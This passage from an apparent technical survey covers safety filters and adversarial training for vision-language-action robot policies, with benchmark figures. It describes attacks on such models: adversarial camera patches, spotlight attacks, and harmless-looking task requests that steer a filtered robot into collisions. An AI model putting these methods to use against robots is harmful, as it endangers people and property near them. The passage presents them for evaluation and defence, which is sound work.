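| 0.15 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | Cut to 0.1 m/s |
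| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | The robot stops approaching |
| 0.08 m | −0.02 m | −0.04 m/s | The robot backs away at 0.04 m/s |

The last row shows that the same condition also brings a robot back out if it has somehow got inside the margin.

α determines how late and how hard the robot brakes. With α = 2, the filter starts to slow a robot moving at 0.6 m/s when it is 0.40 m away, and the initial deceleration is α times the speed, or 1.2 m/s². With α = 10, the filter does nothing until the robot is 0.16 m away, and the initial deceleration is then 6 m/s². Both values are mathematically valid, but a heavy arm may not be able to brake at 6 m/s².

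A real command also has a direction. The filter chooses the velocity u closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition:

u_safe = argmin ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

This is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve in milliseconds. If the proposed velocity already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Suppose instead that the arm is 0.30 m from a vase, and the model proposes moving at 0.6 m/s towards the vase and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the vase to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone, so the arm tends to slide past. Each additional obstacle adds one condition to the program.

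A moving obstacle uses up part of the allowance. If a person 0.30 m away walks towards the robot at 0.3 m/s, only 0.1 m/s of the 0.4 m/s remains for the robot. At 0.20 m the allowance is 0.2 m/s, so the robot has to back away at at least 0.1 m/s. The filter therefore needs an estimate of the person's speed as well as their position.

### Finding the obstacle

A VLA doesn't output distances to objects, so the filter needs its own way to locate them. It must also identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, because a filter that kept the arm away from everything would stop the robot from picking up a cup when asked.

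Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe AEGIS, which they present as the first CBF filter for a VLA. It works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that object and draws a box around it.
3. Depth measurements turn the pixels in the box into points in space. A program discards the farthest 20% of these points and keeps the largest cluster.
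4. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, stands for the gripper.
5. While the arm moves, the filter computes h from the gap between the two ellipsoids and adjusts each command.

The filter measures the gap by placing a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and computing how far beyond it the obstacle's ellipsoid lies. If the obstacle is entirely on the far side, the two cannot be touching. As the arm moves, the filter tilts the plane to find the position that gives the largest gap.

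Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and both ellipsoids completely enclose the real objects. The enclosure is doubtful because their processing discards the farthest fifth of the points, which may be stray readings or part of the object, such as the neck of a bottle. The proof also covers only the gripper and the one object that the vision-language model named.

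Naming the obstacle takes too long to repeat at every step. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), a similar pipeline running on a laptop took about 1.1 seconds for naming and almost half a second for detection, while the robot needed a new command every 0.05 seconds. AEGIS therefore locates the obstacle once, at the start, and does not detect later movement. Agarwal's filter keeps the ellipsoid's original shape and shifts its centre by tracking a patch of pixels every fifth step, which takes about 3 milliseconds. An obstacle moving at 50 mm/s travels 12.5 mm between updates. The tracking assumes that the obstacle slides without turning much or changing height.

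KNOWS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids naming obstacles by treating every movable object as one, except the object the VLA is reaching for. It identifies that object from the VLA's attention heads, the parts of the network that weigh how relevant each patch of the image is. Park, Zhang and colleagues scored all the heads in π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, over four episodes and found that a few concentrate on the object the arm is moving towards. KNOWS reads the best of these heads at every step, adds up its output over recent steps, and divides by each object's size in the image so that large objects are not favoured for their size. If no object scores clearly highest, KNOWS treats them all as obstacles.

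Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds, but the full filter needs 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, mostly to find the objects in the image. Park and colleagues tested the filter with a VLA that behaves normally. A manipulated VLA that heads for the wrong object would presumably attend to that object too, so KNOWS would remove it from the list of obstacles. AEGIS has a related weakness because its vision-language model reads the user's instruction before it names the obstacle.

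Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, don't identify individual obstacles. Their filter divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark each cell as occupied or free. It then solves Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics, over the free space:

∇²h = f, with f negative in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle surface.

The solution is positive everywhere in free space and falls smoothly to zero at each surface, so it can serve directly as the CBF for obstacles of any shape. Computing it on a fine grid is slow. With 1 cm cells throughout a workspace 2.4 m across, each update took 262 milliseconds. Wilkinson and colleagues combined a 3 cm grid for the whole workspace with a 1 cm grid around the task, which cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

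The sensors also detect the arm, so the filter has to delete readings close to it, or the robot would try to avoid itself. That would delete readings of any obstacle already that close at the start, too. The filter also ignores the object to pick up and the place to put it, so a detector error could make it ignore something the robot should avoid.

### Blocks of actions and the rest of the arm

A VLA usually outputs commands in blocks. In Agarwal's tests, π0.5 produced ten commands per call, enough for half a second. A filter that approved the whole block at the start could miss someone who reached in after 0.2 seconds. Agarwal's filter therefore checks each command against the arm's measured position just before the arm executes it. When the filter changes a command, the VLA does not take the change into account until it computes the next block, so the later commands in the current block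 are based on the wrong arm position.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that these deviations can accumulate until the arm no longer follows the VLA's intended motion. Their filter draws straight lines between the points the VLA requested in each block, and steers the arm back towards this path whenever the safety conditions allow. In their tests on a physical arm, the VLA produced a block of 16 actions ten times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second.

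The filters also differ in how much of the robot they protect:

| Filter | Obstacle positions | Protected parts |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Fixed at the start | Gripper |
| KNOWS | Updated at every step | Gripper |
| Agarwal's filter | Updated every fifth step | Gripper, wrist and forearm |
| VLPSA | Updated continuously from depth sensors | Whole arm and the object it holds |

A filter that protects only the gripper may let the forearm knock over a glass while the gripper reaches past the glass. Agarwal adds four ellipsoids along the wrist and forearm, each with its own condition in the quadratic program. With everything else held constant, this reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 31.31% to 25.19%. The elbow and upper arm remain uncovered. The filter also has to predict how each part of the arm will move when the gripper follows a command, and the arm's own controller may move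 the arm into a different posture from the one predicted.

Wilkinson and colleagues cover the arm's surface with sample points and impose the condition at every point. They enlarge the obstacles by the spacing between the points, so nothing can pass between the points. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around that object as well, with extra room in case it slips. Adding these points cut the share of episodes with a collision from 23.3% to 8.8%.

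### Collisions avoided and tasks completed

All four groups tested on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that Hu and colleagues made by adding obstacles to an existing benchmark. It has 32 scenes, each run for 50 episodes, with the obstacle either near the target object or across the arm's path. Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. Three later studies ran π0.5 on the same scenes with and without a filter. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks and two levels of difficulty.

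| Study | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| | AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| | Agarwal's filter | 27.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| | AEGIS | 27.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| | VLPSA | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| Park and colleagues | None | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% |
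| | Exact obstacle position, fixed at the start | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| | KNOWS | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% |

Without a filter, π0.5 hit something in roughly four out of five episodes. Its developers trained the tested version on scenes without these obstacles, so the collision rate reflects the unfamiliar clutter more than the model's skill. Every filter greatly reduced collisions, and none lowered the overall share of completed tasks. When two other groups ran AEGIS, it avoided about as many collisions as Hu and colleagues had reported, which is good evidence that the effect is real. The gain in completed tasks is less certain. It was 5 percentage points in Agarwal's runs and 19 in Wilkinson and colleagues' runs.

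The studies aren't directly comparable. Agarwal counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. Wilkinson and colleagues exclude contacts in which the simulator's simplified shapes touch but the visible objects do not. They also gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle instead of letting a vision-language model choose it, so their AEGIS results leave out one source of error.

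VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but it completed slightly fewer tasks without a collision. Most of the extra collisions it avoided became episodes in which the robot neither collided nor finished the task. These made up about 39% of episodes with VLPSA, 19% with AEGIS and 5% with no filter. On tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA lowered completion from 49.5% to 39.0%, although it nearly doubled the share completed without a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the filter push the arm off its path, after which the VLA tried to pick up an object that the filter kept it from touching. A filter cannot plan a detour, and the VLA has no information about why the arm isn't following its commands.

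Whether stopping short is better than a collision depends on the obstacle. VLPSA's result is clearly preferable when the obstacle is a person's hand, but an owner might reasonably choose AEGIS when it is a plastic bottle. Finding out how often a filter changes commands that were already safe would require a separate measurement.

The differences are larger when obstacles move. Park and colleagues added scenes in which an obstacle moves into the robot's way for a second and a half and then stops. With a fixed filter given the obstacle's exact starting position, the robot collided in 70.8% of these episodes, hardly better than the 76.3% without a filter. With KNOWS, it collided in 26.9%. In Agarwal's moving scenes, collisions fell from 65.6% without a filter to 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the filter that tracks the obstacle. AEGIS probably did better there than the fixed filter did in Park's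 scenes because Agarwal's obstacles often moved only a few centimetres or moved away, and in one of the six conditions did not move at all.

Tests on physical arms are much smaller. Agarwal ran 16 episodes with a filter and 16 without. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without, and it completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an arm that twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and the barrier function h stayed positive throughout. These trials show that the filters can run on real hardware, but there were too few trials to estimate a collision rate.

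Developers can also train the VLA to avoid obstacles, which adds no computation while the robot runs. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained eight VLAs on 19,664 generated demonstrations without collisions. A motion planner computed the paths, so people only had to mark a few key positions for each task. On cluttered tables, the trained π0.5 completed 58.0% of tasks and collided in 2.7%. This collision rate is far below any in the table above, but the scenes differ from those in the table and resemble the training data.

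When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects, the collision rate rose to 6.3%. For unfamiliar objects in a person's hand, a tenfold increase in demonstrations lowered the rate only from 12.7% to 10.0%. A planner that knew the exact positions of everything completed 87.0% of the same tasks without a collision, against 51.3% for the VLA. In most of its failures, the VLA hesitated, ran out of time or picked up the wrong object rather than colliding with something. This kind of training teaches a model to move around obstacles, whereas adversarial training prepares it for inputs that someone has altered. Neither gives a limit that holds at every step, so adding a filter is still useful.

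### Rules that depend on what an object is

A geometric filter would let a robot carry a full cup of water over an open laptop, because the cup never touches the laptop. Brunke and colleagues (2025), cited by Park and colleagues, use CBFs to enforce semantic constraints of this kind, which depend on what the objects are as well as where they are.

A control barrier function can enforce such a rule once someone has expressed it as a quantity the robot can measure. For the laptop, h could be the horizontal distance from the cup to the laptop's edge, minus a margin, with the condition active only while the gripper holds something that can spill. To prevent pouring, h could be the largest permitted tilt minus the current tilt. With a limit of 15 degrees, a current tilt of 10 degrees and α = 2 per second, the filter would let the cup tip by at most 10 degrees per second. The filter enforces these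 limits as strictly as it enforces collision limits. The difficult part is recognising the laptop and that the cup is full, and a vision-language model usually does this.

Rules such as "don't leave the stack unstable" have no obvious distance to measure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a network that takes the rule itself as text. Their method comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that asks whether the robot can still avoid failure if it does its best from now on. It gives each state s a value:

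V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

where h is negative in a failed state, a is an action and f(s, a) is the state that follows. The value is therefore the worst h that the robot will meet on its best available path. If it is negative, failure is already unavoidable. An object sliding towards the edge of a table may have a negative value before it falls, although nothing has yet gone wrong.

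Tabbara and colleagues train a network, called a critic, to estimate this value for a proposed action under a written rule. If the estimate is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the filter generates alternatives and, from those above the threshold, picks the one closest to the proposed action. A user can change the rule by rewording it, whereas an ordinary learned filter would need retraining.

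They built two versions of the filter. One receives the true state of the simulation, including the position of every object and an exact encoding of the rule. The other receives camera images and the written rule, and processes both with the image and language encoder from π0.5. The true-state version tests whether a network can learn to enforce many different rules when it has perfect information. The camera version must also interpret what it sees, and only this version could run on a real robot, because no robot receives the exact position of everything around it. If the camera version performed worse, that would mean the filter had learned the rule but could not reliably tell from images when the rule applied.

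Tabbara and colleagues tested the camera version on simulated pick-and-place, table wiping and block stacking. They report that it reduced violations and partly transferred to new rules of a familiar kind. The threshold is meant to absorb the critic's errors, but it can do so only if they are small. Someone also has to define failure before training starts. For spilled liquids and toppled stacks, the researchers consider using vision-language models to label failures, and they tested eleven on the task. If the labelling model misunderstood a rule, it would train the critic on wrong labels, much as a mistranslated rule gives a plan checker the wrong formula.

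### Errors in the measured distance

Every filter here relies on an estimate of where things are. For example, when the arm measures 0.30 m to an obstacle, with α = 2 and a margin of 0.10 m, the filter allows 0.4 m/s. If the true distance is 0.25 m, it should allow only 0.3 m/s. If the error persists, the arm may creep forward until the measured distance is 0.10 m and the true distance is 0.05 m. An error larger than the margin could let the arm touch the obstacle while h still appears positive.

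Agarwal notes that robust versions of the CBF allow for a bounded error in the estimated state. The idea is to assume the worst case within the bound. If the measured distance may be too large by up to e, the speed cap becomes

v ≤ α(d_measured − e − m).

With e = 0.05 m, the speed cap at a measured distance of 0.30 m is 0.3 m/s, which is safe even if the true distance is 0.25 m. An error in the obstacle's direction does more harm at higher speed, so a full treatment also tightens the limit as the commanded speed increases. This margin in effect makes every obstacle 5 cm bigger on all sides, which may close the gap the arm needed to reach through. The designer also has to find out how large e can be.

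The median error in the centre of the fitted ellipsoid was 20.8 mm. When Agarwal deliberately shifted the ellipsoid by 25 mm, 92.0% of the reduction in collisions remained, and at 50 mm, 72.6% remained. In the scenes where the obstacle moved farthest, collisions occurred in 22.4% of episodes with camera-based tracking and 18.4% when the system was given the obstacle's exact shape and motion. Perception errors therefore explain only a small part of the remaining collisions. The rest must have other causes, such as the uncovered elbow, the approximate model of the arm's motion, or the missing term for the obstacle's speed.

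Averages also did not show a systematic mistake in six of 624 episodes, in which the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong name and the filter protected a different object. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee depends on sensors never underestimating an obstacle's size. They report that some collisions remained even with noise-free simulated sensors, partly because the sensors never observed some obstacles.

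### When no command satisfies every limit

The conditions can contradict each other. Suppose an arm is 0.15 m from a wall behind it and 0.15 m from a person in front who is moving towards it at 0.3 m/s. With the same α and margin as before, the gap between the arm and the person may close at no more than 0.1 m/s, so the arm must retreat at 0.2 m/s or more. The condition for the wall limits that retreat to 0.1 m/s. No velocity satisfies both conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution. A single fast obstacle can cause the same problem if the arm would have to retreat faster than its motors allow.

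The designer must choose what the filter does next, and the choice matters a great deal for security. KNOWS stops the arm. Agarwal's implementation carries out the original command and records the event, so it drops the protection when the situation is most dangerous. Agarwal proposes adding a safe fallback. Without one, someone who can crowd the arm with obstacles could presumably switch the filter off. Other designs add a slack variable, a number that lets the program break a condition for a penalty. The program then always returns a command, but that command may be slightly unsafe. If a designer uses slack, it seems better to apply it to the task, as Wilkinson and colleagues do, and keep the safety conditions strict.

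### Looking only one step ahead

Because the filter picks the best command for the present moment, it may steer the robot into a position from which no later command can keep it safe. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, tested whether someone could cause this deliberately. Their attacker knows the robot's filter and its settings, the obstacle layout and the robot's next job. The attacker can't alter the software or sensors, and can only submit an ordinary task request, as any user could. The robot has to be able to complete its original job without interference, and the attacker's request has to be harmless by itself.

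Such requests caused collisions in simulation under seven types of safety filter, including those based on CBFs. Bao and colleagues then repeated one scenario for each type on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and saw the same kind of failure. The extra request changed the arm's posture and speed, and the robot collided when it resumed its original job.

This can happen because the speed cap derived above assumes that the robot can change velocity instantly, whereas a moving arm has momentum. If the filter reacts too gently, the arm may touch the obstacle before it has reversed. If the filter requires a strong reaction, the motors may be unable to provide it, and the program has no solution. In one case, Bao and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the filter's reaction. The collision disappeared, but the failure returned at higher values. The safe range was narrow, and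 they expect it to differ between tasks and obstacle layouts, so no single default setting would work for all of them.

They also built a tool, SIREN, that searches for such requests automatically in simulation. In their results table, it found 3,277, which is 1.86 times the 1,760 found by random search with the same number of trials. The abstract gives the ratio as three, which the table doesn't support. The text also gives the number of scenarios as 35, but the table lists 40, and its percentages work out only with 40. The totals probably include some runs in which the robot got stuck without hitting anything, since SIREN counts both collisions and getting stuck as failures.

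Random search succeeded in 35% of its trials, so an attacker would hardly need a sophisticated tool in these scenarios. But Bao and colleagues chose scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable, and they say they cannot estimate how common such scenarios are. Their attacker also knows all the filter's settings, and their tests leave out errors in the robot's perception, which could make an attack harder.

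A lasting solution would be a controller that predicts several steps ahead and keeps a safe continuation available at every point. Bao and colleagues call this an open research problem for humanoids. Reachability methods like that of Tabbara and colleagues are meant to do the same, though a learned estimate of the future can be wrong. Bao and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, robots should not accept new requests in the middle of jobs they have already scheduled. A hospital robot would then finish delivering medicine before fetching a visitor a glass of water. Fetching the water would still leave the arm in a particular posture for the next job, but the visitor could not easily predict that job.

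## Training the action policy to withstand attack

A safety filter can keep an arm from hitting a vase, but if a sticker on the table has misled the VLA, the arm may still pick up the wrong object. Adversarial training changes the VLA itself. Developers alter the training inputs to make the model fail, then train it to act correctly on those inputs. In published tests, mostly in simulation, this restored part of the task success lost to attacks.

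### One training step

Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the usual formulation in 2017, for models that classify images. Applied to a VLA, it is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε.

Here x is a camera image, y is the action that a demonstrator took, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L measures how far the model's action is from y. The inner maximum is the largest loss that a change δ to the image can cause without altering any pixel by more than ε. The outer minimum selects the weights that make this loss smallest on average over the training data.

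Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a short search called projected gradient descent. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, ε is 8 levels, and each step of the search moves a pixel by 2 levels. One training step then works like this:

1. The program adds a small random change to each image in the batch.
2. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
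3. It pulls back any pixel that has moved more than 8 levels, so a pixel that started at 120 stays between 112 and 128.
4. It carries out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

Each of the ten search rounds needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and the weight update needs one more, so training takes about eleven times the usual computation. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) needed 114 hours on one graphics card to train SmolVLA, a small open model, without any search. With the search, training would take about 52 days. They considered this too much computation and used random changes instead, while other teams cut the search to a single round. A weaker search finds milder changes, so the model may remain vulnerable to an attacker who searches longer.

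### What changes when the model controls a robot

Unlike an image classifier, a VLA acts many times in one task, and each action changes what its camera sees next. According to *STRONG-VLA* (2026), altered inputs cause early errors that accumulate until the arm is far from its intended path, especially in long tasks. The formula above doesn't capture this accumulation, because L compares one predicted action with one demonstrated action.

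Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, attribute the problem to how developers train VLAs. A model that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations never trains on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. In theory, its errors can then grow with the square of the task's length, whereas those of a model that practises and corrects itself grow only in proportion to the length. Training on single steps can still help. In a pilot study, they found that a lower loss on single steps went with a higher success rate on whole tasks, with a correlation of −0.95.

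An attacker can alter a VLA's text instruction as well as its image. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, and replacing "beside" with "on" gives a different instruction. Developers therefore collect rewordings that keep the meaning and train on the ones the policy handles worst. Image changes must also leave the correct action unchanged, because training uses the same target y whatever δ is.

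Very small changes to the input can break a VLA. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites earlier work in which altering pixels by at most 16 levels cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an open model, from 95% to under 5%. It adds that adversarial training typically restores 10–50% of the lost robustness and lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 5–15%.

### A patch attack and its matching defence

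An attacker can place an object in front of the camera instead of slightly altering every pixel. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced EDPA, an attack that computes a single square patch to place in the camera's view. The attacker needs only the weights of the model's encoders, which turn images and words into numbers. The patch distorts the encoded image and weakens its match with the instruction. Two earlier patch attacks, UADA and UPA, need all the model's weights and were designed specifically for OpenVLA.

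The matching defence retrains only the image encoder, E. If E₀ is the original encoder, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch, training minimises

½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖².

The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean images unchanged, and the second makes its output on a patched image match its output on the same image without the patch. The program improves the patch by one search step per training step and starts a new patch every 1,000 steps, so the encoder trains on many patches at different stages of the search. Because the encoder still represents images in the same way, the rest of OpenVLA needs no retraining.

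Xu and colleagues tested the result on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark from which SafeLIBERO was built. The paper gives failure rates, which the table converts to task success:

| Task group | Original, no patch | Original, EDPA | Retrained, no patch | Retrained, EDPA | Retrained, UADA | Retrained, UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% | 0% | 82.1% | 60.6% | 34.6% | 53.4% |
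| Object | 88.0% | 0% | 82.7% | 41.4% | 41.2% | 56.1% |
| Goal | 73.1% | 0% | 77.2% | 26.1% | 8.4% | 31.7% |
| Long | 51.9% | 0% | 51.0% | 8.8% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 0% | 73.3% | 34.2% | 21.7% | 38.6% |

Training recovered a little under half of the performance lost to EDPA and lowered the score on clean images by about 1.5 points. Performance on the long tasks recovered least, as one would expect if errors accumulate. The last two columns show results against UPA and UADA, which were not used in training. Without the defence, OpenVLA completed under 3% of tasks against either attack, so the protection carried over fully to UPA but only partly to UADA. However, all three attacks use patches of the same size, and it is unclear from the main account of the experiment whether the team computed new patches against the retrained model, as a determined attacker would.

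The choice of model mattered at least as much as the training. π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, completed 53.9% of tasks with EDPA patches in both of its camera views and no defence. The patches often resembled robot arms, and Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA's encoder may rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because it learned mostly from outside cameras, which always show the arm. π0 also trained on wrist-camera images from the start. The models differ in other ways too, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

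### Two methods named RobustVLA

Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA trains a model against many kinds of disturbance at once. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first measures errors on altered images and instructions, and the second measures errors when the program adds the worst noise it can find to the demonstrated actions. At each training step, a selection rule picks one way to alter the input, favouring changes that raise the loss most but still trying those it has rarely used. The program also searches for a damaging image change of up to 8 levels per pixel.

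The team tested π0 on LIBERO with 17 kinds of disturbance. Averaging the published results by type gives these success rates:

| What the team disturbed | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Camera images (6 kinds) | 62.6% | 90.0% |
| Instructions (3 kinds) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| Surroundings (3 kinds) | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Actions (5 kinds) | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| All 17 | 62.6% | 76.6% |

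The selection rule seems to have been important, because training on randomly chosen input changes gave an average of 61.8%, slightly worse than no extra training. Actions remained the weak point. Action noise of 2.5% of the permitted range cut the original π0 to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely.

These results are better evidence about faults than about attacks, because nobody computed the 17 disturbances to defeat this particular model, as Xu and colleagues computed their patches. The disturbance closest to an attack was a set of misleading prompts with ambiguous or distracting text, and success on those rose only from 79.2% to 80.2%.

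A second method called *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning after the initial training. The VLA acts in simulation with noise added to its images and actions, so its training includes the consequences of its mistakes. The method penalises the VLA when a small change in the image would change its action a lot, rather than searching for the worst input. A second penalty discourages abrupt changes in behaviour between training updates.

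Zhang and colleagues derive both penalties from a bound. The reward that the model loses, compared with an ideal one, is at most proportional to

H · L_r · L_fᴴ · (ε₀ + Σδᵢ + λε_s + σ√d).

H is the number of steps, L_r is how fast the reward changes with the situation, and L_f is how much one step can amplify a difference between two situations. In the brackets, ε₀ is the model's initial distance from the ideal, Σδᵢ is its total shift over all updates, λ is its sensitivity to the image, ε_s is the size of the image error, and σ√d is the motor noise across d action dimensions. The penalties shrink λ and the δᵢ, but training cannot remove the motor noise.

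The factor L_fᴴ shows why long tasks are difficult. If each step amplifies a difference by 1%, the difference grows about ninefold over the 220 steps allowed for LIBERO's Spatial tasks and about 177-fold over the 520 allowed for its longest tasks. A bound that large does not rule out complete failure, so it explains why sensitivity matters but guarantees nothing about a particular robot.

The gains were small. With disturbed images, the method completed 82.5% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 80.8% for the best alternative. With noisy actions, it completed 54.8%, compared with 53.5%. With both, a version that gradually increased the noise completed 82.1%, compared with 78.2%. The noise was random, so the study doesn't show how well the model would withstand an attacker.

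### Robustness to lighting at the cost of colour

Watanabe and colleagues attacked VLAs with a spotlight. The attacker can set the spotlight's height, beam, brightness and colour, but has no access to the model's internals. In simulation, SmolVLA completed 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% of tasks in three LIBERO groups under normal light. It completed none under the worst settings that an automatic search found. Random settings cut success to between 7.8% and 22.4%.

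One defence is to vary the colours, brightness and contrast of the training images. Success under the worst spotlight recovered to 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2%, but the retrained model had learned to ignore colour. It did equally well on black-and-white images, on which the original model almost always failed.

The training had broken the condition that a change must not alter the correct action. The random changes covered every hue, so a red ball was sometimes turned blue while the word "red" stayed in the instruction and the target action stayed the same. Ignoring colour was the best way to lower the loss. The damage didn't show up on LIBERO because its tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart objects of the same shape by colour. Xu, Guo and Zhang's teams also relied on LIBERO for their main results, so they could have missed similar damage.

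On a physical arm, Watanabe and colleagues asked for either the red or the blue of two identical balls. They compared the original models and the naively trained ones with ChromaGuard, their corrected method, which varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but never hue:

| Model | Training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | No lighting changes | 78.8% | 21.3% |
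| | All colours varied | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| | ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5 | No lighting changes | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| | All colours varied | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| | ChromaGuard | 51.3% | 55.0% |

With all colours varied, about 90% of SmolVLA's failures in normal light came from choosing the wrong-coloured ball. ChromaGuard eliminated those errors and was more reliable than the original model even without an attack. ChromaGuard did not help π0.5 use colour. All of π0.5's remaining failures in normal light came from choosing the wrong-coloured ball, and its success rate was near 50%, which is what a robot would get by choosing between two balls at random. Watanabe and colleagues attribute this to π0.5's earlier training, since the original π0.5 also confused the colours.

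Each cell is based on 80 trials, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. The lamp stayed fixed during each test, and the researchers say they did not test lights that change over time or attackers who respond to the robot. They present both the attack and ChromaGuard as tools for exposing weaknesses.

### Training under a limit on safety costs

A model can also learn to avoid harm without any attacker in the picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, a different group from the one behind the second RobustVLA, trained a VLA to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping its expected safety costs under set limits:

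maximise R(θ), subject to Cᵢ(θ) ≤ bᵢ for every type of cost i.

Each unsafe event, such as a collision, adds 1 to the cost. The program puts a penalty weight on each cost, raising the weight while the cost is above its limit and lowering it once the cost falls below it. This is also a min-max problem, which may be why people confuse it with adversarial training, but the maximum is over the penalty weights rather than over altered inputs.

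The team built a simulated benchmark of homes with five kinds of hazard: narrow corners, obstacles that have left the camera's view, clusters of fragile objects, objects balanced on edges, and dangerous equipment. It compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning for task success alone:

| Task | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: cost per episode | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost per episode |
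|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.4 | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.1 | 92.8% | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 43.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Total cost fell by 83.58%, and success rose by about three percentage points. Training on simple one-room scenes without the hazards instead raised the cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 5.0 and lowered success to 64.5%. On deliberately impossible tasks, SafeVLA still accumulated a cost of 2.2 per episode, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

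SafeVLA still averaged about eight violations per fetching episode, because its limit applies to an average and not to each step. Hu and colleagues, who built the AEGIS filter, object that this approach treats safety as a penalty to trade against reward and enforces no boundary while the robot runs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) makes a similar criticism and separates safety from reward. It pursues reward only where a learned estimate indicates that the robot can still stay safe, and trains recovery near unsafe states. Across five benchmarks, it reports 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher.

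The SafeVLA tests did not include an attacker, but the results when the scene changed hint at how it might cope with one. Changing the objects' colours raised the safety cost of the fetching task to 15.3, nearly double its normal value, and an attacker could choose the colours that raise it most.

### Attacks and robots outside the training

A defence against one kind of disturbance usually gives limited protection against others. Guo and colleagues tested BYOVLA, an existing method that edits distracting details out of the camera image. It raised π0's average success with disturbed images by four percentage points and gave no measurable gain elsewhere. RobustVLA did better, since training on action noise alone also helped with dead pixels. But its training did not include external forces pushing the arm, and success under those forces rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

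A physical patch can change pixels far more than pixel limits assume. A model trained against changes of 8 levels has been trained on a pixel moving from 120 to 128, whereas a printed patch can turn that pixel fully black or white. Xu and colleagues trained on patches instead, which replaces the limit on pixel change with a limit on area. Their patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or about 5%. If the camera moves to half the distance, the same patch covers four times the area, about 20% of the image, and the training included no patch that large. Xu and colleagues tested only in simulation. Their patches could also cover an object the robot needed to see, and no training can restore information that is missing from the image.

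It is also unclear whether the gains carry over from one robot to another. Guo and colleagues tested on a Fairino FR5 arm after fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations per task from that arm. On one task under disturbances, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of trials and π0 in 37.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 95.0% and 65.0%. The robust training took place on the same arm, so the experiment showed that the method works there but did not test whether robustness learned on another robot carries over.

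SafeVLA's policy moved from simulation to a physical two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles while picking up objects. However, separate software converted the camera images into object positions for the policy, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the policy would handle real camera images itself. Fine-tuning a robust model for a new robot may also make it less robust.

### Certified bounds for whole tasks

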